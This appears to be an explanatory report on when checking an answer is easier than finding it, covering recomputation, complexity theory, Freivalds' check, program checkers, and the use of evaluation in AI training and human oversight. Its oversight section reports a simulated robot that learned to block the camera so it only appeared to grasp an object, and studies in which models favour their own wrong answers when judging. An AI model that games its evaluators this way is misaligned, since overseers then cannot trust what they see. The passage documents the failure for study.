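# Verification by recomputation versus re-solving: when checking an answer is easier than finding it

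## Two ways to check an answer

Checking an answer means deciding whether to accept it without already knowing the correct one. One basic way is to solve the problem again and compare the results. The other is to use the answer to calculate something the problem already states, and see whether the two match. The second method often takes less work, and it can expose a mistake that solving the problem again would repeat. Mathematicians, computer scientists and AI researchers use both methods, but they disagree about how widely the second method's advantage applies.

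A shopping problem shows the difference. Pens cost £3 and notebooks cost £5. Someone buys 12 items for £46. How many are notebooks?

Let n be the number of notebooks, which leaves 12 − n pens. The bill is then 5n + 3(12 − n), or 36 + 2n. Setting 36 + 2n equal to 46 gives 2n = 10, so n = 5.

Re-solving means working the problem again without using that 5, then comparing the two answers. The second attempt can follow the same algebra or a different route. For instance, if all 12 items were notebooks, the bill would be £60, which is £14 too much. Each notebook swapped for a pen saves £2, so there must be seven pens and five notebooks, which matches the original answer.

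Recomputation starts from the answer of five notebooks. Five notebooks and seven pens cost £25 + £21 = £46, which is the total in the problem, so the answer passes. Suppose the solver had instead miscalculated 46 − 36 as 12 and arrived at six notebooks. Six notebooks and six pens cost £30 + £18 = £48, so that answer fails. This check uses no algebra and doesn't repeat the subtraction that went wrong, whereas someone who re-solved the problem could easily make the same mistake again.

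Both methods are old classroom advice. In *How to Solve It*, a 1945 handbook for students and teachers, the mathematician George Polya listed questions to ask about a finished solution, including, side by side, whether one can check the result and whether one can derive it differently. He also warned against repeating an argument in exactly the same way, because "where we stumbled once, there we are likely to stumble again" if nothing else has changed. He advised anyone who must repeat the steps to at least reorder or regroup them. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on software that justifies its own output, also traces recomputation back to grade school, where one checks the claimed answer c to the subtraction a − b by adding b to c and looking for a.

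One variant of recomputation, called a masked-given check here, swaps the unknown with one of the stated facts. Polya used this swap to make new problems from solved ones. For example, a student who can find the diagonal of a box from its length, breadth and height can also find the height from the length, breadth and diagonal, since the same relation connects all four. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, used the swap to check language models' answers. They hid one number in a question, stated a candidate answer as fact, and had the model work out the hidden number. In the shopping problem, one might hide the price of a notebook. Seven pens account for £21 of the £46, which leaves £25 for five notebooks, or £5 each, which matches the price in the problem.

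### The general form

Here x stands for the facts a problem states (the two prices, the number of items and the total in the shopping problem), and y stands for a candidate answer. The relation R(x, y) holds exactly when y is a correct answer for x. In the shopping problem, it holds when y is a whole number from 0 to 12 and 5y + 3(12 − y) = 46. Goldreich (2008) defines a search problem in these terms in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, a textbook on the difficulty of computational problems. The solutions for x are all the values of y for which R(x, y) holds. A method solves the problem if, for every x, it returns one of these solutions or correctly reports that none exists.

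Solving means searching for a y that satisfies R, while recomputation evaluates R for a y we already have. A shopper who knows no algebra could solve the problem by recomputation alone, trying each of the 13 possible values. This method works well when there are few possible answers. The difference between searching and evaluating begins to matter when there are billions, because trying them all becomes impractical.

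The relation has to include everything the problem asks for. Two notebooks and twelve pens also cost £46, but they make 14 items, so a check that recomputed only the total would accept that answer. Goldreich's definition also requires a solver to notice when no solution exists, which testing a single candidate does not cover. If the bill were £47, no whole number of notebooks would fit, but testing candidates one at a time would establish this only after all 13 had failed.

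In this report, the *solver* is the person, program or model that produces the candidate answer. The *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects that answer, and papers on language models usually call it a verifier. A *given* is a fact or number stated in the problem. A *false acceptance* is when the checker accepts a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* is when it rejects a correct one. For example, a checker who miscalculates the price of seven pens at £3 each as £24 will get a total of £49 and falsely reject the right answer.

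A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and the two error rates should be considered separately. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates in a study of 37 language models. A checker that accepts everything never rejects a correct answer, but it is useless. The harm from a given false acceptance rate also depends on the number of candidates. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and a search produces 1,000 candidates, only one of them correct, the checker will accept about 50 wrong ones.

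### Cost, errors caught and independence

Discussions of checking often mix three separate questions: how much work a check takes, which errors it catches, and whether it fails in the same places as the solver.

Checking the answer to the shopping problem takes nearly as much work as solving it. Solving it takes a few lines, and recomputing the total takes two multiplications and an addition. For other problems, the difference can be large. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples across the whole range. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did. Preparation can also make checking easier. Wei notes that a competition problem is trivial to check with the answer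 key, though someone has to produce the key first.

Easy checks differ in how many wrong answers they catch. One could check only that the number of notebooks is a whole number from 0 to 12. This takes almost no work and would catch an answer of 5.5 or 30, but it accepts twelve wrong answers along with the right one. Recomputing the total takes slightly more work and catches every wrong number of notebooks, because each notebook bought in place of a pen adds £2 to the bill and only one number brings it to £46.

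A checker is *independent* of a solver if the solver's error on an answer doesn't make the checker more likely to err on it. Suppose the solver swaps the two prices while reading, taking pens to cost £5 and notebooks £3. The equation becomes 60 − 2n = 46, which gives seven notebooks. If the same person solves the problem again with the same misreading, they will get seven again, so the agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Recomputing the total from the printed prices gives 35 + 15 = £50, so the checker rejects the answer. But if the checker uses the swapped prices too, the total is 21 + 25 = £46 and the checker accepts it.

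*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about medical images, measured this kind of dependence. It collected wrong answers from six models across five datasets and had every model judge all of them. The judging model was not told which model had produced an answer and had no memory of writing any of them. Even after the analysis allowed for some models being more lenient and some producing more convincing errors, models consistently accepted wrong answers more readily when the answers were their own. Hiding the author's name and starting a fresh conversation were not enough in this study to make a model an independent judge of its own answers.

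### Where checkers matter in AI

The simplest use of a checker in AI is to choose among several answers. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a common practice is to sample several answers and take the most frequent. This discards a correct answer whenever a wrong one is more common. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took four samples per question from small models on the school-level GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and JEEBench, which is drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Always picking a correct answer when at least one of the four was correct would have beaten the majority vote by 6, 12 and 18 percentage points respectively.

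To recover part of that loss, Agrawal and colleagues used a checker whenever the samples disagreed. The checker compared the facts each solution relied on with the wording of the question and tested whether the conditions for the solution's method held, without solving the problem again. It then passed or failed each candidate. With a stronger model as the checker, accuracy rose above the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. With the solver itself as the checker, and the same instructions, candidates and decision rule, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

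That experiment is a good reason to consider a check's independence separately from the computation it takes. Neither checker re-solved anything, yet one helped and the other did harm, so avoiding a second solution did not by itself make the check independent. (The helpful checker was both a different model and a stronger one, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.) The check also took a fair amount of extra computation, equal to 44% of that used for the original four samples on GSM8K, 83% on MATH-500 and 100% on JEEBench.

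Checkers also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a reward. Because someone or something has to decide which attempts earn one, Wei considers the ability to verify solutions equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the idea that verifying is easier than generating as the working premise of this kind of training, and of methods that sample many answers and keep the best. Accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than when choosing among finished answers, because it makes the model more likely to produce similar answers in future, rather than just giving the user one wrong answer.

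Checking also matters for oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people, including on work they could not do themselves. A shopper who could never have set up the equation can still add up the price of five notebooks and seven pens. The hope is that something similar holds for long proofs and large programs. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that software such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, has made this practical for complex arguments, with the machine checking the answer and the human checking the question.

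The human's part of that arrangement may not be the easier one. If someone types in £48 instead of £46, a flawless checker will confirm that six notebooks is correct, but only for the mistyped amount. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* makes the related point that checking takes little effort only once a specification exists, and that weaknesses in the specification carry over into everything that relies on it. In the notation above, somebody must write down R before anyone can evaluate it.

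### Three views

Opinion on how far the advantage of checking extends falls roughly into three camps.

The most common view is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) explains the intuition behind this view, which is that a solver has to search over possible approaches while a checker looks at one attempt. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the psychology of memory, where recognising something differs from recalling it, and to the study of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

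Critics of the view that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one argue that it only looks easier because people picked the familiar examples for their checkable answers.

A third view, specific to language models, is that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to check answers, because whatever led it to a wrong answer also affects how it judges one. Measurements by Lu and colleagues give this some support. Models that solve more problems tend to be more accurate checkers overall, but the stronger solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or from a model in the same family.

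## The view that checking is usually easier than solving

People who think checking is usually easier than solving often begin with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work a problem takes grows with its size. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in at most about n^k steps, where n is the size of the input and k is a fixed number such as 2 or 3. It is in the class NP if its solutions are reasonably short and some algorithm can check a proposed solution within a limit of the same form. In terms of the relation R(x, y), a problem is in NP when a computer can quickly evaluate R for a given y, and it is also in P when a computer can quickly find a suitable y or report that there is none.

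The usual example is 3-SAT. It has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to choose values that make every clause true. Here is a small case with four variables:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Setting a and c to true and b and d to false works, because a satisfies the first clause, c satisfies the second, and "not b" satisfies the third. Setting a and b to true and c and d to false fails at the second clause. Testing an assignment takes one pass over the clauses, looking up three values in each.

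Finding a satisfying assignment looks much harder. The lecture notes *Satisfiability* describe the naive algorithm, which tests all 2^n assignments. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, one test requires looking up at most 1,200 values, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Textbooks usually state 3-SAT as the yes-or-no question of whether any assignment satisfies a formula. An algorithm that answered this quickly could also be used to find a satisfying assignment. After a first yes, the search would set the first variable to true and run the algorithm again to check whether the remaining formula still has a solution. If not, it would switch that variable to false. Repeating this for each of the n variables would give a full assignment after n such checks.

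Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that 3-SAT is NP-complete, which put satisfiability at the centre of the P versus NP question, as the survey *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes* recounts. NP-complete means that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula that has a solution exactly when the original problem does. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

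Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch gave some reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. Gasarch is more impressed by the fact that one such algorithm would put all of NP in P. He doesn't consider either reason a proof.

### How much P ≠ NP would establish

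A proof that P ≠ NP would show that 3-SAT is harder to solve than to check in the worst case. For any algorithm that always answers correctly, and any fixed power of n, some formula would take the algorithm more than that many steps. The proof would not necessarily show how often such formulas arise in practice.

Typical formulas may be easy. SAT solvers, the programs engineers use for such problems, often solve practical formulas very quickly, though they still fail on some. Random formulas are mostly easy too, unless the ratio of clauses to variables is close to a critical value. Almost every formula well below that value has a solution, and almost none well above it does. In those ranges, one can predict whether a random formula has a solution from this ratio alone and nearly always be right, which takes about as little work as testing a single assignment.

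Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the size of the gap between checking and solving either. An algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm, so P ≠ NP doesn't rule it out. For 1,000 variables, it would take roughly 10^30 steps (using base-2 logarithms), while trying every assignment would take about 10^301.

The easy check also works in only one direction. As with the £47 bill, testing a single candidate can't confirm that no solution exists, and nobody knows a short check that would work for every 3-SAT formula without one. And P ≠ NP has no bearing on problems that are already in P, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, or on tasks like judging an essay, for which nobody has written down a relation R at all. (Critics add that membership of NP already presupposes an easy check.)

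### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, specialists widely assumed a much larger gap between checking and solving than P ≠ NP requires. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, considered such a conjecture reasonable because, after more than fifty years, the best algorithms for NP-complete problems barely improved on brute force.

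In August 2026, the record running time for 3-SAT with n variables, as listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, was about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n). For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, far fewer than the 2^100 possible assignments. But each extra variable multiplied the work by about 1.307, and if ETH holds, no series of better algorithms can bring that factor arbitrarily close to 1.

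AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis in October. An internal Claude model found the core of one algorithm on October 16 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both results come with Lean proofs. The notation 2^o(n) means that, as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

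In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound on the number of steps as 2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n)) times a polynomial factor, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks to zero, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables and is still one half at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits.

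In practice, the gap between checking and solving is as wide as it was. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input, so the old 1.307^n method is still better on any formula that anyone will ever run.

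The theoretical position has changed more, as the table sets out for 3-SAT.

| | Before October 2026 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one assignment | One pass over the clauses | One pass over the clauses |
| Best known worst-case bound for solving | About 1.307^n steps | 2^o(n) steps |
| What specialists assumed solving must take | At least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | More than any polynomial, if P ≠ NP |
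| Proof that solving takes more than polynomial time | None | None |

The refutation narrowed a gap that had only been assumed. P versus NP remains open, so no one has proven that solving 3-SAT takes longer than polynomial time. *P vs. NP for Dummies* gives one informal version of the question, which is whether brute-force search is ever essentially the best possible method. For 3-SAT, this version no longer matches the formal question, because brute force is not the best possible method for very large formulas, but the best method may still take longer than any polynomial.

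The result also doesn't carry over to NP as a whole. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, and the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps. Translating either problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT needs more than 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. If c were one half, a formula with 10,000 variables would still need more than 2^100 steps.

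Checking can also be easier than solving for problems in P. The 3SUM problem, for example, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Checking a proposed triple takes two additions however long the list is, while a solver may have to read every number, so checking certainly has some advantage. Researchers had long conjectured that the solver's work must grow essentially as n² for a list of n numbers. Gasarch reports that Anthropic found an algorithm that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1% of the steps compared with n² for a list of a million numbers.

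These results have barely changed expert opinion on P versus NP itself. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He then raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogous conjecture about computing with additions and multiplications.

### Wei's verifier's law

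Jason Wei's 2025 essay on the asymmetry of verification extends the idea from the exactly defined problems of complexity theory to ordinary work, and in particular to what AI systems can learn. Wei writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. He also cites BrowseComp, a test in which an AI model has to find an obscure fact online from a set of clues. Finding it may mean going through hundreds of web pages, but a direct search can show whether a proposed answer fits the clues.

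Wei acknowledges exceptions. Reading someone else's data-processing code closely enough to be sure it works can take as long as writing it. Other tasks take longer to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Wei also cites Brandolini's law, the quip that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it.

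When an answer isn't naturally easier to check than to find, preparation can sometimes make it so. An answer key makes a maths problem easier to check, and test cases do the same for programs. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, runs each submitted program on stored inputs, so nobody has to read the code. Preparation may help only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones immediately confirms many answers but may omit a correct one.

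An answer key is re-solving done in advance, and its advantage comes from reuse. Suppose a problem takes an hour to solve, a carefully checked key takes three hours to prepare, and comparing an answer with the key takes ten seconds. For a single answer, preparing the key takes longer than solving the problem again. For 1,000 answers, the key and the comparisons take just under six hours, whereas solving the problem again for each answer would take 1,000 hours. Reinforcement learning is much closer to the second case, because a model makes many attempts. If the key is wrong, checking against it will reject every correct answer and accept every answer that makes the same error.

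From these observations Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely
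- the check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them

Wei's example of a problem with all five is fitting 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve has worked on problems like this by what Wei calls a clever form of guess-and-check. A program can test whether any of the 11 hexagons overlap or stick out, then measure the outer hexagon, and everyone agrees that smaller is better. The measurement is enough to rank the candidates and guide the search, but proving that the best candidate is the smallest possible would require ruling out every smaller hexagon.

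Wei's explanation for the law is that training adjusts a model in many small steps, and a fast, accurate check allows more steps with more information in each. This is plausible, but his evidence is weaker than the word "law" implies. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. We can therefore learn little from these benchmarks about how AI does on tasks that are hard to verify, which is the comparison the law needs. Wei's stronger prediction, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, is also hard to test, because one can always attribute a failure to the task being unsolvable or to AI needing more time.

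The events of late 2026 fit the prediction. A formal proof has nearly all of the five properties, though it offers little ranking because it only passes or fails. Within about a year and a half of Wei's essay, AI systems had refuted ETH and proved VP ≠ VNP, with Lean proofs for both.

### Judging work one could not produce

Wei focuses on training AI to succeed at tasks. The AI safety researchers Jan Leike and Paul Christiano have used the same asymmetry to argue that people can supervise AI systems on work they couldn't do themselves.

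A person can recognise a backflip without knowing how to control a robot's joints to perform one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, relied on this to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each pair, and a separate model learned to predict these choices. Its predictions served as the robot's reward, so nobody had to demonstrate the movement or write a formula for a good backflip. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour.

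*Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* defends the assumption with examples well beyond NP. A buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to build either, and spectators can follow a sport they play badly. Academic research is a harder case because reviewers often disagree, but reviewing a paper still takes far less time than doing the research. Leike hoped that AI systems could take over much of the research on making AI safe, with people judging the results.

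Neither Christiano nor Leike thought that unaided judgement would always be enough. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) address tasks that are too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. They proposed breaking such a task into smaller questions that a person can answer with help from AI. Leike and colleagues (2018) suggested training AI assistants to help with evaluation. To judge a novel written by AI, for instance, a person might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. Both proposals rely on the smaller judgements being easier than the original task.

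The 2017 research also showed how checking can fail. In one test, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judged the video correctly, but it didn't show whether the robot was holding the object. There is a longer dispute about outsourced work, partly over how often this happens with ordinary products and services.

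### The minimum-spanning-tree algorithm

A result from November 2026 is a more demanding test of Leike and Christiano's argument than backflips. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, showed how to find one without randomness in time proportional to the number of links. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had worked on it for about two years.

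The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model, 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". In the passage Aaronson quotes, they say they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Other researchers soon built on it. In *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Zadeh (2026) adapted one of the argument's constructions to find the tree with fewer than 5.824 cost comparisons per link, where an earlier follow-up had needed up to 944. Similarly, in October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali took only days after the announcement to post simpler proofs that ETH is false.

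This is good evidence that people can evaluate a solution their whole field had failed to find. But the evidence is limited to experts checking proofs, which lay out every step for inspection, unlike a business plan or a medical recommendation. We also don't know how long the verification took, so the case shows that checking was possible, but not how much less work it took than finding the algorithm.

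Apart from the work of checking the paper, the spanning-tree problem had its own gap between checking and solving. A proposed network is the cheapest possible if no unused link costs less than any link on the route that already joins the same two towns. Dixon, Rauch and Tarjan showed in 1992 how to check this in linear time. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites their work alongside the new algorithm. Before November, the best proven time bound for finding the tree without randomness was longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any realistic network. Checking therefore had a small theoretical lead for 34 years, until a better solving method matched its growth rate.

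Checking never takes more cost comparisons than solving on this problem. As Zadeh notes, any method for finding the tree can be used as a check by running it, breaking ties in favour of the proposed links, and seeing whether the same tree comes out. But checking needn't take fewer comparisons. Suppose the possible links form a single ring. The cheapest network then leaves out the most expensive link, and finding that link among m links takes m − 1 comparisons. Confirming a proposed choice also takes m − 1, because every other link has to come out cheaper in at least one comparison, and each comparison has only one cheaper link.

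## How cheap checks are built in mathematics and computing

Some problems have an easy check. A shopper can add up a bill, and a computer can test an assignment against a list of clauses. For other problems, the obvious check takes as much work as solving. One can check 47 × 36 = 1692 by dividing 1692 by 36, but long division is no easier than the multiplication. For these problems, someone has to design an easier check, and there are usually some errors it can miss.

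### Casting out nines

Casting out nines checks arithmetic by comparing remainders after division by 9. Repeatedly adding a number's digits until one digit is left gives its remainder, with 9 counted as 0. To check 47 × 36 = 1692, we first find the remainders of 47 and 36. For 47, 4 + 7 = 11 and 1 + 1 = 2. For 36, 3 + 6 = 9, which counts as 0. The product should have remainder 2 × 0 = 0. The digits of 1692 add up to 18, and 1 + 8 = 9, which also counts as 0, so the answer passes.

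The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 9. A 6 in the hundreds place is worth 6 × 99 + 6, and only the last 6 affects the remainder after dividing by 9.

The work of casting out nines grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications, while checking the product by casting out nines takes adding up about 4,000 digits.

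The check misses every error that is a multiple of 9, so a wrong answer chosen at random would pass about one time in nine. But people don't make mistakes at random. Swapping two digits, a common copying mistake, always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so the check can never catch it. For example, the wrong answer 1962 passes because it is too large by 270, or 30 × 9.

The check is also weak in this example because 36 is a multiple of 9, so the expected remainder is 0 whatever the other number is. If someone misread 47 as 46 and got 1656, a checker using the correct 47 would still accept it.

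Casting out elevens catches both 1962 and 1656 as wrong answers to 47 × 36. The check alternately adds and subtracts a number's digits, starting from the right. For 47 this gives 7 − 4 = 3, and for 36 it gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the product should have remainder 9 after division by 11. The correct answer, 1692, gives −2, which is equivalent to 9, but 1962 gives 4 and 1656 gives 6. Casting out nines and elevens together misses only errors that are multiples of 99.

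Partial checks of multiplication date back to at least the ninth century. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) mentions one in the algebra book of the mathematician al-Khwarizmi.

### Freivalds' check

A fixed check always misses the same errors, and a common mistake may be among them. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check for matrix multiplication that avoids this by making a random choice each time.

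A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the school method takes n³. To check a claimed product C, Freivalds' method does the following:

1. Choose a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 at random.
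2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the result differs from A(Br).

If C is correct, A(Br) equals Cr for every column vector r. Computing Br first saves work, because A(Br) equals (AB)r but takes only two multiplications of a matrix by a column. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes that the full check, including Cr, takes three such multiplications of n² steps each.

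Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], with each matrix written row by row. The correct product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a solver returns 51 as the last entry.

| r | A(Br) | Cr with the wrong entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |

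Multiplying a matrix by r adds up the columns where r has a 1. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) uses this fact to analyse the method. In this example, the error is in the second column, so the choice (1, 0) misses it. Exactly half the possible choices of r miss the error here.

A wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. Once every entry of r except the jth has been chosen, the ith entry of Dr is some number s if the jth entry of r is 0, and s + d if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error. After k rounds with fresh random choices, the probability of accepting a wrong product is at most 2^-k.

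Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes at most three million. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million, and a wrong product passes all of them less than one time in a million.

The randomness matters because a fixed check of row and column totals can miss errors. Some methods for detecting hardware faults use such totals, and *Gaussian Variant* points out that they miss infinitely many error patterns even for 2 × 2 matrices. In the example, [[20, 21], [42, 51]] has the same row and column totals as the correct product, although all four entries are wrong. Freivalds' check with r = (1, 0) rejects this matrix, since (20, 42) differs from (19, 43).

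The bound assumes that the solver fixes C before learning r. A solver that knew r in advance could produce a wrong matrix that passes. If the calculation uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, drawing the entries of r from the full range 0 to p − 1 makes a wrong product much less likely to pass. With a prime near a billion, the chance of it passing a single round is at most about one in a billion.

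How much work Freivalds' method saves also depends on the job. *Maverick* (2026), which concerns checking the calculations behind a language model's output, notes that the method saves none when the job is to multiply a matrix by a single column, because the check and the job each take about n² steps. But if the same matrix A multiplies many columns, the checker can multiply the random vector r by A once and reuse the result. Each further check then takes only about 2n multiplications, provided that r stays secret.

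For two full matrices, the check has less of an advantage over faster multiplication methods. When Freivalds published it, the fastest known method took about n^2.81 steps, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016). *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives a best bound of n^2.371552. The fastest possible method was unknown in August 2026, so a method faster than those now known could still remove most of the check's advantage, as happened with spanning trees.

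*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) explains that Freivalds' original check for matrix products works in any number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Shortest-route problems use a matrix product that takes minimums instead of sums, and no operation undoes a minimum the way subtraction undoes addition. An error in a larger number can also leave the minimum unchanged. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* says that checking these products seems much harder.

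### Program checkers and the less-work rule

Casting out nines and Freivalds' check each suit one operation. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan presented a general theory of program checkers in 1989. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition. A checker receives a program P, an input I and a number k that sets how confident the result should be. It can also run P on other inputs. It must meet two conditions:

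- if P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2^-k
- if P is wrong on I, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2^-k

Rubinfeld (1996) notes in *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* that if program P is right on input I but wrong elsewhere, the checker may output either verdict. The definition therefore allows a checker to reject a correct answer because the program has a bug on some other input.

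Under this definition, every problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, one that re-solves the problem with a correct program and compares the answers. To rule this out, Kompella and Adleman require the checker's own time, not counting calls to P, to be o(T), where T is the time it takes to solve the problem. As inputs grow, the checker's time must shrink toward zero as a fraction of T.

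In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) use the term "little-oh" property for the requirement that a checker be faster than every correct algorithm for the problem, and they trace it to Blum and Kannan. The requirement serves more to make the checker different from the program than to save time, since a checker that fast can't be one of those algorithms. Rubinfeld presents it as an answer to the worry that the checker may itself have bugs, because it makes the checker "quantifiably" different from the program without requiring a proof that the checker is correct.

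Two different programs are less likely to have the same bug, but they can still be based on the same misreading of the problem, as with the swapped prices.

The rule also requires knowing T. When T is unknown, as it often is, Kompella and Adleman compare the check against the best known method instead. By that standard, the spanning-tree check stopped qualifying once Khanna and colleagues' algorithm matched its linear time.

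#### Checking graph isomorphism

Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism shows how a checker can use calls to the program it is checking. A graph is a set of points, with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other.

Suppose P returns "yes". The checker marks a point of G by making a small change around it, marks a point of H in the same way, and runs P on the altered graphs. If P returns "no", the checker tries another point of H. Once it finds a match, it keeps those marks and moves on to the next point of G. Either the checker ends up with a complete renaming, which it can verify line by line, or it finds no match for some point, which contradicts P's earlier "yes".

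If P returns "no", there is no renaming to verify, so the checker flips a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the names of its points, and runs P on the shuffled copy and G. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, a correct program returns "yes" exactly when the coin picked G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so P's output matches the coin only half the time. The chance that a wrong "no" passes 100 rounds is 2^-100.

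The checker itself does little work. Shuffling a graph of n points takes about n² steps, while László Babai's algorithm for solving the problem takes somewhat more than polynomial time in the worst case. But verifying a "yes" for two graphs of 100 points can require about 5,000 calls to P. The less-work rule does not count those calls, so a checker can satisfy it and still take far longer in total than running P once.

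#### Fewer calls and weaker guarantees

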